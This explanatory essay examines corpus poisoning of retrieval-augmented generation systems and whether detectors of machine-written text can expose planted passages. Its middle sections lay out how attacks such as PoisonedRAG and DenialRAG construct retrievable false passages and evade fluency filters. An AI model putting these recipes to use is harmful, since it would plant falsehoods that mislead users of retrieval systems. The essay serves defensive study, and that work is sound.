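# Detecting machine-written text as a way to find poisoned documents in retrieval systems

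## Planted documents in retrieval systems and why their authorship might matter

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions in which a system fetches passages from a collection of documents and passes them, along with the question, to a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Search assistants, customer-support bots and company help desks use it. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method because a collection of documents is easier to update and to trace to a source than what a model has learned in training.

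An attacker who can add a text to a retrieval system's collection can try to change the system's answers, and in experiments a handful of planted texts among millions has been enough. Many of the published attacks use a language model to write these texts, so an obvious defence is to run a detector of machine-written text over the collection and distrust whatever it flags. The usefulness of this defence depends on how far machine authorship is evidence that a text was planted to mislead, since the two are separate properties.

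### From question to answer

Suppose a user asks, "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" The correct answer is Sam Altman. A retrieval system does most of the work of finding it before anyone asks. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a survey by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), describes the process. The operator gathers documents, splits them into passages of limited length, and runs each passage through an embedding model. The model turns the passage into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The stored passages are called the corpus.

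When the question arrives, a component called the retriever turns it into a vector too and computes a similarity score for each passage $T$ against the question $Q$:

$$\text{score}(Q,T) = \text{sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T))$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the embedding models for questions and passages, and sim is usually a dot product or cosine similarity. The retriever returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores, and experiments often use $k = 5$. Some systems then reorder these candidates with a second, slower model. Finally, the answering model receives the question and the top passages in one prompt and writes a reply. Given five passages about OpenAI's leadership, it should answer "Sam Altman".

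That score does not measure truth, so a false passage about OpenAI's chief executive can match the question as closely as a true one, or more closely.

### What a planted passage must do

Now suppose an attacker wants the system to answer "Tim Cook", who is known for running Apple. This attack is called corpus poisoning. A poisoned passage is one that an attacker planted to make the system give a chosen answer. Every other passage is clean, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The example comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). Later work reuses it, including *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), which is about tracing a wrong answer back to the passages that caused it.

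Work in this literature usually assumes a "black-box" setting, in which the attacker cannot read the corpus, query the answering model, or inspect or query the retriever. The attacker can only leave text where the operator will collect it, for example by editing a Wikipedia article, putting up a web page, or, for an insider, adding a file to the company's own knowledge base. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) adds user uploads and pages built to rank well in search engines. In the "white-box" setting, the attacker also knows the retriever's internal parameters. This is plausible because many systems use a retriever that anyone can download.

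Corpus poisoning differs from two related attacks, training-data poisoning and prompt injection. Training-data poisoning alters the model, whereas corpus poisoning leaves both the retriever and the answering model unchanged. Prompt injection plants an instruction ("when asked about OpenAI, answer Tim Cook"), but the typical poisoned passage contains only a false claim. *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) draws this second distinction for its own test passages.

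Zou and colleagues reduce the attacker's task to two conditions. The retrieval condition requires the passage to rank among the top $k$ for the target question. The generation condition requires the answering model to give the false answer once the passage is in its prompt. A passage can meet one condition and fail the other. One containing only the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" would rank very high but leave the answer unchanged, while a persuasive article claiming that Tim Cook now holds the job might never rank high enough to be retrieved.

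### How PoisonedRAG builds one

PoisonedRAG, which has become the standard attack in the field, uses a separate piece of text for each condition and joins them as $P = S \oplus I$, where $S$ gets the passage retrieved, $I$ carries the false answer, and $\oplus$ means concatenation.

The attacker makes $I$ first. They give GPT-4 the question and the false answer and ask for a text of about 30 words that would lead a reader to that answer. Then they test the text by giving it to a model as its only context and asking the question. If the model does not answer "Tim Cook", they ask GPT-4 for another version, up to 50 tries. For the running example, GPT-4 wrote a short news item about a surprising change of leadership in 2024, in which "Tim Cook decided to embark on a new journey" and joined OpenAI as its chief executive.

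For $S$, the black-box attacker copies the question, reasoning that no other text could be more similar to it. The finished passage therefore begins with "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", followed directly by the news item. The attacker produces five different passages for the question this way and plants them all.

Zou and colleagues tested this attack on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with a corpus of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Google's PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of them. The paper's abstract gives a general figure of 90%. For 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the system retrieved a planted passage only three times and no answer changed as a result, so an operator watching overall accuracy would not notice the attack.

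A comparison on the same questions shows that both halves of the passage contributed to the attack. Because the attacker plants five texts and the retriever returns five, the middle column gives both the share of retrieved passages that are planted and the share of planted passages that are retrieved.

| Text planted for each question | Planted share of the top five | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
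| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A token string optimized for the retriever | 99% | 1% |
| The model-written text alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question plus the model-written text | 96% | 97% |

The model-written half makes the attack succeed. On HotpotQA, another question set, planting that half without the copied question in front worked every time.

### How the headline figure has aged

The 97% success rate dates from 2024 and comes from a set-up that favoured the attacker. There were five planted passages and the prompt had room for five, so almost all the text given to the answering model was poisoned. In a separate test, Zou and colleagues controlled how many of the five passages were planted, and the success rate fell to 48% when only one was.

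Real collections tend to hold many passages with the right answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, re-ran the black-box attack on Natural Questions and found that its success rate fell from 62% to 11% when they added extra passages supporting the correct answers. Operators also split documents into pieces, which can break up a poisoned text, and users do not phrase questions as the attacker expected. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, found that slight rewording could halve the effectiveness of earlier attacks.

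Newer answering models reduce the problem only somewhat. When Zhurekbay and colleagues allowed the attacker a single planted text, the PoisonedRAG version succeeded on 30% to 46% of questions against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, depending on the question set. A rival design from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) succeeded on 69% to 91% against the same model. It presents the true answer as out of date, in the running example with a note that older sources list Altman but the latest records confirm Cook.

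These percentages may be slightly too high, because most of the experiments count an attack as successful whenever the false answer appears anywhere in the reply. Even "some sources name Tim Cook, but the CEO is Sam Altman" would count. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, object that a reply can mention an answer without endorsing it, and show that the choice of criterion can change which defence looks best. When Zou and colleagues checked GPT-4's replies by hand, their success rate fell only from 97% to 92%, so the attack remains a threat.

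### Gibberish and prose

The second row of the table is an older kind of poison that doesn't resemble a news item. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) start with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and change one token at a time. At each step, they pick a random position and shortlist 100 replacements using the retriever's gradients, which estimate how changing a token would affect the similarity score. They then measure the actual effect of each replacement and keep the best. After 5,000 steps, the passage scores very high for a group of questions but is no longer coherent English. One passage made for basketball questions includes "rookie russell arbitration outrageous bull mega litter bulls elk parades".

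Such strings can be very good at getting retrieved. A set of fifty, built from Natural Questions against a retriever called Contriever, reached the top 20 for 94% of the questions in a financial collection that the attacker had never seen. But they have two drawbacks for an attacker who wants the system to answer "Tim Cook". They contain no false fact, which is why they changed only 1% of answers in the table. The attacker also needs access to the particular retriever, because strings made for one almost never worked on another, even a closely related one.

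These strings are also easy to spot. Zhong and colleagues scored passages by the probability that GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, assigned to each token, and the scores separated the strings from Wikipedia text almost perfectly.

The other family is fluent, model-written prose like the Cook item, and some attacks combine the two. The white-box version of PoisonedRAG replaces the copied question with an optimized string and keeps the model-written text after it, so a line of nonsense precedes a well-formed paragraph. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It removed more than 99% of the passages with gradient-optimized tokens, but between 21% and 62% of those from an attack that has a language model propose the tokens and favours the natural-sounding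 ones.

Zou and colleagues, by contrast, had reported that perplexity barely separated even their optimized passages from clean ones. Their test is hard to rely on, because the "model" they name as the source of the scores, cl100k_base, is a tokenizer. A tokenizer splits text into units and cannot supply a perplexity by itself. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore the better guide for passages with optimized tokens. There is less room for dispute about wholly fluent passages, because they contain little strange text for a filter to detect. Munir and colleagues go further and describe model-written poison as often more fluent than genuine web text.

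### Why attackers let a model do the writing

The main reason to write planted documents with a language model is that it takes little work. PoisonedRAG needed between one and three GPT-4 queries per passage on average, and copying the question in front of the passage takes almost no time. Optimizing a token string with the older method, HotFlip, took four hours per document until Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reduced it to 15 minutes on the same hardware in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. The resulting documents still performed poorly without access to the retriever, which writing with a language model doesn't require.

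The model that writes the passages doesn't have to be strong, either. With two worked examples in the prompt, Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, wrote passages that succeeded 92% of the time in Zou and colleagues' original set-up. A model's output also varies from one run to the next, so the five passages on Cook's new job all differ. When Zou and colleagues deleted exact duplicates from the corpus, the success rate did not change.

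A person could write the Cook item, which is three sentences long, but an attacker with 100 target questions needs 500 such items, each checked against a model.

Later attacks still use a language model to write the passages, but give it more elaborate instructions. DenialRAG uses two model calls. The first extracts the key terms of the question, and the second writes a passage of at most 100 words that asserts the false answer, names the true one, dismisses it as a common mistake, and ends by citing an official-sounding source. Hu and colleagues trained a language model specifically to write such passages, rewarding it for those that the retriever ranks highly, that change the answer, that still work when the question is reworded, and that have low perplexity. Mu and colleagues draw a general recipe from the literature, in which a language model writes both halves of the passage and a final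 step smooths the result until it resembles ordinary text.

### The inference from authorship to poisoning

If fluency hides these passages from filters that look for strange text, perhaps their authorship gives them away. The reasoning has three links:

1. Poisoned passages are machine-written.
2. Detectors recognize machine-written text.
3. Clean passages are mostly not machine-written.

If the first two hold, a detector run over the corpus will flag the item about Tim Cook. If the third also holds, and the detector seldom mistakes human writing for a machine's, it will flag little else, so a flag becomes a good reason to suspect a plant. All three have to hold. In the Natural Questions experiment, the attacker planted five passages per question among 2.7 million, or about two in a million. If the detector also flagged a sizeable share of the clean passages, nearly all the flagged passages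 would be clean.

The detector, whether it uses word-choice statistics or training on labelled examples, has no information about who runs OpenAI. If a company's press office has a model draft a correct notice naming Sam Altman as chief executive, the detector may correctly flag the notice as machine-written, but an operator who removes it as poison has raised a false alarm and discarded a correct answer. Even a perfect detector will let the Tim Cook story through if a person wrote it.

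## How detectors recognize machine-written text

A detector of machine-written text gives each passage a score, and the operator flags every passage whose score falls on the machine side of a chosen cutoff. Zero-shot detectors base the score on how well a language model predicts the passage, so they need no examples of machine-written text. Trained classifiers learn the difference between human and machine writing from a large set of texts whose authorship is known.

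### Average log-likelihood

A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and picking one, usually a likely one. The same model can score a finished text. At each position, it reports the probability it would have given to the token that actually comes next, and the detector averages the logarithms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

Here $x_j$ is the token at position $j$, $x_{<j}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, and $n$ is the number of tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-likelihood, so predictable text has a high average log-likelihood and a low perplexity.

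Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing. In *Fast-DetectGPT*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attribute this to models favouring statistically likely tokens, while people choose words for their meaning. Predictability also varies more within human writing. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection*, Basani and Chen (2025) measured how surprising each token was in 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4 Turbo. The machine essays clustered at low average surprise, and their surprise varied less from token to token.

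This method needs only one language model and one pass over the text, and the scoring model can be different from the one that generated it. Bao and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a small open model, as the scorer and measured an AUROC of 0.94 on ChatGPT's texts and 0.82 on GPT-4's. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written text above a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

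The weakness of relying on perplexity is that some subjects are more predictable than others, whoever writes about them. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara who is an astrophysicist, and the result had a higher perplexity than the average human text because few texts put those two words together. A detector that processes only the finished text cannot account for the prompt that asked for them.

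Detectors can also mistake familiar human text for machine-written text. On Wikipedia passages, average log-likelihood distinguished human text from Llama 2 13B text no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), even when Llama 2 did the scoring. This is likely because the model's training data included Wikipedia, which makes the human passages predictable too. The result matters for retrieval because the PoisonedRAG corpus also came from Wikipedia.

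### Fast-DetectGPT

One remedy is to compare each token with the alternatives that the model considered at the same position. An earlier method, DetectGPT, did something similar by making about a hundred slightly altered copies of the passage and scoring each one. Fast-DetectGPT reduces this to a single pass and, in Bao and colleagues' timing test, cut the work from 22 hours to four minutes. Its score, which they call conditional probability curvature, is

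$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \tilde{\mu}}{\tilde{\sigma}}$$

The term $\log p(x)$ is the log-likelihood of the whole passage. To get the other two terms, the detector uses the original passage as context and draws a substitute for each token from the model's predictions at that position. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the mean $\tilde{\mu}$ and standard deviation $\tilde{\sigma}$ of the substitutes' log-likelihoods. The score is how many standard deviations more predictable the passage is than a typical draw from the model. In Bao and colleagues' tests, machine-written passages scored around 3 and human-written ones close to 0.

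If the model allows only three words at each position after "Cook" in the invented sentence "Cook will lead the company", we can calculate the mean and variance with exact sums instead of random draws. In the first row, for example, the expected log-probability is 0.5 × (−0.69) + 0.3 × (−1.20) + 0.2 × (−1.61) = −1.03.

| Text so far | Word used | Other options | Log-probability of word used | Expected log-probability | Variance |
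|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | will (0.5) | has (0.3), now (0.2) | −0.69 | −1.03 | 0.13 |
| Cook will | lead (0.6) | join (0.3), helm (0.1) | −0.51 | −0.90 | 0.32 |
| Cook will lead | the (0.8) | a (0.1), its (0.1) | −0.22 | −0.64 | 0.69 |
| Cook will lead the | company (0.7) | firm (0.2), lab (0.1) | −0.36 | −0.80 | 0.49 |
| Total | | | −1.78 | −3.37 | 1.63 |

The score is (−1.78 + 3.37) / √1.63 = 1.24, which suggests a machine wrote the text. Replacing "lead" with "helm" hardly changes the meaning, but if the other probabilities stay the same, the log-likelihood falls to −3.58 and the score to −0.16, about what a human text would get.

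Fast-DetectGPT raised the AUROC on ChatGPT's texts from 0.94 to 0.96 and on GPT-4's from 0.82 to 0.91. Its AUROC was 0.88 on the Wikipedia passages where average log-likelihood was no better than guessing. Fast-DetectGPT needs the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which are easy to get from an open model run locally. Proprietary models do not provide all of these probabilities, so *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the missing ones.

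### Binoculars

Binoculars, the method of Hans and colleagues, also corrects for how predictable a text ought to be, but it uses two closely related models and divides where Fast-DetectGPT subtracts:

$$B = \frac{\log \text{PPL}}{\log \text{X-PPL}}, \qquad \log \text{X-PPL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{v} p_1(v \mid x_{<j})\,\log p_2(v \mid x_{<j})$$

The numerator is the ordinary log-perplexity of the text. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, runs over every word $v$ in the vocabulary and measures how improbable one model's predictions are, on average, under the other model. An unusual topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays about the same. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below 0.901, the cutoff under which Binoculars classifies text as machine-written.

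We can reuse the toy sentence if we assume that the two models agree exactly, although real pairs do not. The cross-perplexity then comes from the "expected" column, and the ratio is 1.78 / 3.37 = 0.53 with "lead" and 3.58 / 3.37 = 1.06 with "helm". The two versions again fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, and caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's news articles, stories and essays while wrongly flagging one human text in 10,000. The two models must share a tokenizer, because the formula compares their predictions token by token. They must also work well in the language of the text. With the Falcon pair, Binoculars missed much of the machine-written text in Urdu and Bulgarian. *VietBinoculars* (Nguyen and Akilesh, 2025) switched to a Vietnamese pair for this reason.

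The detector can mistake famous human texts for machine-written ones. Hans and colleagues tested eleven, and three were misclassified, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. They note that this is consistent with how the detector works, since a model that has memorized a text could well produce it.

These methods are a few years old, but researchers still use them. *SPADE* (2026), a paper on a newer detector, compares it with both methods, running them on more recent model pairs from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families.

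### Trained classifiers

Developers build a trained classifier by collecting human and machine texts, labelling them, and adjusting a neural network until it can tell the two apart. Many start from RoBERTa, a language model built for analysing text, and fine-tune it for this task. Running the classifier takes a single pass through a fairly small network. Collecting the examples takes the most work, and the classifier may fail on kinds of text they did not include.

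Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, trained detectors on HC3, a collection of nearly 40,000 questions with answers from both people and ChatGPT. They trained one version on the answers alone and another on each answer together with its question. Including the question helped most with short texts. When detectors trained on full English answers were tested on single sentences, including the question raised the F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine-written texts caught, from 82% to 93%. A retrieval system has a question available when it fetches passages, but not when it first scans its corpus.

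Pangram, a commercial detector, takes the same approach with far more data. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes a pool of about 28 million human documents, all from 2021 or earlier so that few could be machine-written. For the human examples used in training, a language model writes a "mirror", a text on the same subject in the same form, so that the classifier cannot rely on differences in subject to tell human and machine text apart. After a first round of training, the developers run the classifier over the rest of the pool, make mirrors of the human texts it wrongly flags as machine-written, and train again with both. They found that adding random examples eventually stopped helping, because the classifier already got nearly all of them right.

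Emi and Spero work for Pangram, so their 99% accuracy figure is the company's own, but independent tests largely support it. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared Pangram with two commercial rivals, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open-source RoBERTa detector. Only Pangram could keep its false positive rate at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. Trained classifiers vary widely in quality, and the open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to the University of Chicago's summary of the study, BFI's research brief *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

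### The two opposite uses of perplexity

Fluency filters and many authorship detectors both rely on perplexity, but the filters remove text that is too surprising, while the detectors flag text that is too predictable. Kim and colleagues tested one such fluency filter on poisoned passages. Some detectors use average log-likelihood, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also adjust for the subject of the text.

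Gibberish can therefore pass an authorship detector. Hans and colleagues generated random strings of tokens and scored them with Binoculars. The strings averaged about 1.35, compared with around 1 for human writing, so the detector rated them as less machine-like than human prose. The score is reasonable, since a language model would almost never produce such a string. The nonsense that attackers optimize for a retriever is not random, but a language model would also be very unlikely to write it, so it should pass too.

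A zero-shot detector's result is harder to predict for a mixed passage, such as one from white-box PoisonedRAG, because the detector computes one score over both the optimized string and the model-written paragraph. In the toy sentence, one unlikely word in four moved the score from the machine side to the human side, so a line of nonsense could plausibly make a short model-written paragraph score as human-written. Trained classifiers do not use such a formula, and their response to gibberish depends on their training examples.

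An operator could use two filters, one for highly predictable text and one for highly unpredictable text. Text between these extremes would pass both, including most human writing and any poisoned document that a person wrote.

### Choosing a cutoff

With any detector, a stricter cutoff flags fewer human texts but misses more machine-written ones. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human texts that it flags.

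A cutoff score of 0.5 can cause detectors to flag many human texts as machine-written. Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, reproduce figures from RAID, a large benchmark for detectors. At that cutoff, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 23.2% of human texts and a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers flagged 15.8%, while Binoculars flagged none. At 0.95, Fast-DetectGPT's rate fell to 1.7%, but the RoBERTa detector still flagged 10.4%. Li and Wan therefore find by experiment the cutoff at which each detector flags 5% of human texts, then compare how much machine text the detectors catch.

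A false positive rate of 5% is far too high for a retrieval corpus. If people wrote all of the roughly 2.7 million Wikipedia passages in the PoisonedRAG corpus, a 5% rate would flag about 134,000 of them, a 1% rate about 27,000, and the 0.01% rate that Hans and colleagues use about 270. Some common ways of choosing a cutoff don't take these counts into account. Youden's index, which Nguyen and Akilesh use, picks the cutoff with the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. It would choose a cutoff that catches 95% of machine-written passages with 5% false positives over one that catches 85% with 0.1%, although the first flags fifty times as many human passages.

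AUROC, the usual headline figure, hides the difference because it averages over all cutoffs, including many that no operator would use. Imagine two detectors:

- Detector A scores 90% of machine texts above every human text, and can't distinguish the remaining 10% from human writing.
- Detector B scores 5% of human texts above every machine text, perhaps because they are famous passages that the model has memorized, and sorts everything else perfectly.

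Both have an AUROC of 0.95. With a limit of 1% false positives, A catches 90% of machine texts. B catches none, because its cutoff has to sit above most of those misjudged human texts, and no machine text scores that high. Real detectors show milder versions of this. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC was often unrelated to the catch rate when the false positive limit was below 1%. On stories written by ChatGPT, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99, but it caught 87% at a 1% limit and needed a 10% limit to reach 98%.

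Very low false positive rates are also hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research group, tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai at their default settings on AI text and on 495 human passages older than ChatGPT, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. Originality.ai flagged 19 of the human passages and the other two detectors flagged none. With a sample of this size, zero errors are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, which would produce some 16,000 false flags in a corpus of 2.7 million human passages.

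### Why short passages are harder

Each token gives a zero-shot detector a little evidence, much of it noise. In Fast-DetectGPT's formula, the numerator grows in proportion to text length, while the standard deviation in the denominator grows only with the square root of the length. If the pattern of the four scored words in the toy sentence continued, 16 words would score 2.48, twice the original 1.24. By the same rule, the score for a 900-word article separates human from machine text three times as clearly as the score for a 100-word passage in the same style. Chance also affects the score of a short passage more, as "helm" showed.

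The experiments mostly show that longer texts are easier to detect. When Bao and colleagues tested Fast-DetectGPT on stories by ChatGPT and GPT-4, its accuracy rose steadily with length. Length had a less consistent effect on some of the other detectors for GPT-4's stories, and the trained classifiers in the same study got worse on longer texts. Guo and colleagues' answer-only detector had an F1 score of 99.8% on full English answers but only 82% on single sentences. Much of that gap came from its training, because a version trained on single sentences reached 98% on them. Developers who expect short texts should therefore train on short texts, though Guo and colleagues tested only one early version of ChatGPT, answering in its default style.

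Commercial detectors now do better on short texts. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the audit by Jabarian and Imas included reviews of 80 to 130 words and passages of under 50 words. According to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*, Pangram's error rates on short texts generally stayed below 1%, while GPTZero and Originality.ai did well on longer texts but struggled with very short ones.

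Poisoned passages, including those of PoisonedRAG and DenialRAG, tend to be short, which makes them difficult to identify as machine-written. An operator can score whole documents before splitting them, which helps with long articles, but an attacker can plant a document that is only one paragraph long.

### Is there a limit to detection?

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) argue that better language models will eventually defeat every detector. Their argument uses the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if people and machines produce the same texts equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

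The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The true positive rate is the chance that a machine text falls in it and the false positive rate is the chance that a human text does, so the two can differ by at most TV:

$$\text{TPR} \le \min(\text{FPR} + \text{TV},\ 1)$$

AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the bound:

$$\text{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \text{TV} - \frac{\text{TV}^2}{2}$$

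If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit on the true positive rate, which can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV, is even more discouraging for someone scanning a corpus. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector can catch at most 21% of machine texts. To catch 90% at the same rate, TV must be at least 0.89.

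The mathematics is sound, so the disagreement is about how large the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is, and whether it is shrinking. Nobody can measure TV directly, because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it for four sizes of GPT-2 after collapsing the vocabulary into five groups of tokens, and found that the larger models were closer to human text. This is weak evidence about modern chat models, because their additional training to give helpful answers can make them write less like people. Fast-DetectGPT was better at recognizing ChatGPT (AUROC 0.96) than the older GPT-3 (0.87), and Bao and colleagues suspect that this extra training is the reason. But GPT-4 (0.91) was harder to recognize than ChatGPT, so detection did not get steadily easier or harder with newer models.

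Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but object that it applies to a single sample. Given $n$ independent samples from the same author, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections, and it approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows. If the distance for one sample is $\delta$, reaching an AUROC of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of samples on the order of

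$$n \sim \frac{1}{\delta^2}\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon}$$

When the distance between the distributions of human and machine text halves, a detector needs about four times as much text, but detection stays possible as long as the distance is not zero. In one experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, the AUROC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 73% with one sample to 97% with two. The samples can be sentences from a single text, which is another reason long texts are easier to classify. However, sentences on the same topic depend on one another, and Chakraborty and colleagues show that this dependence increases the number of samples needed.

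Their motivating example is a Twitter account with many posts, all by one author. An operator who can trace many passages to one website or uploader can similarly pool the passages' scores. A lone planted paragraph has no other passages to pool with, so the single-sample bound applies. The theorem also describes the best possible detector, which, unlike any real detector, would know the exact probabilities of human and machine text.

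Watermarking adds a statistical pattern that makes machine-written text easier to distinguish from human writing. The generator favours tokens from a secret, constantly changing "green list", and a detector with the key checks whether a text contains more of them than expected by chance. Only whoever controls the generator can add this pattern, so the detector can't identify text that an attacker produces with an open model that has no watermark.

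## What a "machine-written" verdict implies about poisoning

An operator who runs a detector over a corpus learns which passages are probably machine-written, but needs to know which ones an attacker planted. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, discusses the same gap in classrooms. An instructor who sees "98% AI-generated" has to infer from the text's resemblance to machine writing that a machine produced it, then that this student used the machine, and finally that the student broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence, and the detector can help with the first two at most. In a retrieval system, the missing evidence is how often attackers use language models and how often everyone else does.

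### The likelihood ratio of a flag

Four quantities determine how much a flag reveals about poisoning:

- $a$ is the machine-written share of clean passages.
- $w$ is the machine-written share of poisoned passages.
- $t$ is the detector's true positive rate on machine-written passages.
- $f$ is its false positive rate on human-written passages.

The detector can flag a poisoned passage in two ways. Either a machine wrote the passage and the detector recognizes this, which has probability $wt$, or a person wrote it and the detector makes a mistake, which has probability $(1-w)f$. The same reasoning applies to clean passages, with $a$ in place of $w$. Dividing one total by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a flag occurs on poisoned passages than on clean ones:

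$$\text{LR} = \frac{wt + (1-w)f}{at + (1-a)f}$$

To use the likelihood ratio, an operator also needs the base rate, which is how common poison is before any test. This is easiest to express as odds, the number of poisoned passages for each clean one. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If poison is rare, a flagged passage can still be unlikely to be poisoned, even when the ratio is large. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022), on statistics in investigations of medical misconduct, gives the example of a test for a rare disease with a likelihood ratio of 90. Someone who tests positive is still over 11 times more likely to be well than ill.

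The same formula applies to testimony in court. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, consider a witness who is not fully credible and who testifies that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. A juror must judge whether the defendant was there, and then how strongly being there suggests guilt. Here the detector corresponds to the witness, machine authorship to presence at the scene, and poisoning to guilt.

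Schum and Martin point out that the machine-written shares of poisoned and clean passages enter the formula separately, so the ratio between them is not enough to determine the likelihood ratio. If machines wrote all poisoned passages and half of the clean ones, a detector with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$ gives a likelihood ratio of 2.0. If machines wrote 2% of the poisoned passages and 1% of the clean ones, poison is still twice as likely to be machine-written, but the likelihood ratio falls to 1.5 because a larger share of the flags fall on human text when machine writing is rare.

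### What happens as clean text becomes machine-written

The numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative. Suppose that machines write every poisoned passage ($w = 1$), which is the best case for the defender. The first column below uses $t = 0.95$ and a false positive rate of $f = 0.01$. The second lowers $f$ to 0.001, and the third is for a detector that is never wrong.

| Machine-written share of clean passages ($a$) | LR, $f = 0.01$ | LR, $f = 0.001$ | LR, perfect detector |
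|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 950 | unlimited |
| 0.10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.35 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The middle rows are roughly realistic for the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) flagged 10% of the English-language pages in a July 2026 sample, and over a third of those published after ChatGPT's release.

In a corpus written entirely by people, a detector with a tenth of the false positives gives ten times the evidence. At $a = 0.35$, the same improvement raises the ratio only from 2.80 to 2.85. A perfect detector has $t = 1$ and $f = 0$, which reduces the formula to $w/a$, the highest ratio that better detection can reach. Such a detector identifies every machine-written passage but cannot tell which of them are poisoned. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes the typical poisoned passage as well-formed text whose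 only defect is that it is false, which surface statistics do not measure.

An operator can find an upper limit for the ratio without knowing $a$. The denominator of the formula is the share of clean passages that the detector flags. Since poison is rare in the corpus, this is almost the same as the share of all passages that it flags, which the operator can measure by running the detector on a sample. If the detector flags a third of the corpus, poison can be at most three times as common in the flagged third as in the whole corpus, even if the detector flags every poisoned passage.

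A flag can also be evidence against poisoning. As long as the detector flags machine text more often than human text, the likelihood ratio is above 1 when $w$ is larger than $a$ and below 1 when $w$ is smaller. If a company's press office drafts 90% of its notices with a model, and attackers use a model for only half of the documents they plant, the ratio is 0.56. A flagged notice about the chief executive is then less likely to be poisoned than an unflagged one.

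### A million passages

Suppose that a corpus of a million passages contains 100 poisoned ones, all machine-written, and that machines also wrote 35% of the rest. The detector again has $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.01$.

| Kind of passage | In the corpus | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 100 | 95 |
| Clean, machine-written | 349,965 | about 332,500 |
| Clean, human-written | 649,935 | about 6,500 |

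The detector catches 95 of the 100 poisoned passages, but it also flags about 339,000 clean ones. About one in 3,600 flagged passages is poisoned, compared with one in 10,000 in the whole collection. At a minute per flagged passage, a reviewer would need about 5,650 hours to find the 95. Deleting everything flagged would be quicker, but it would also remove a third of the clean text.

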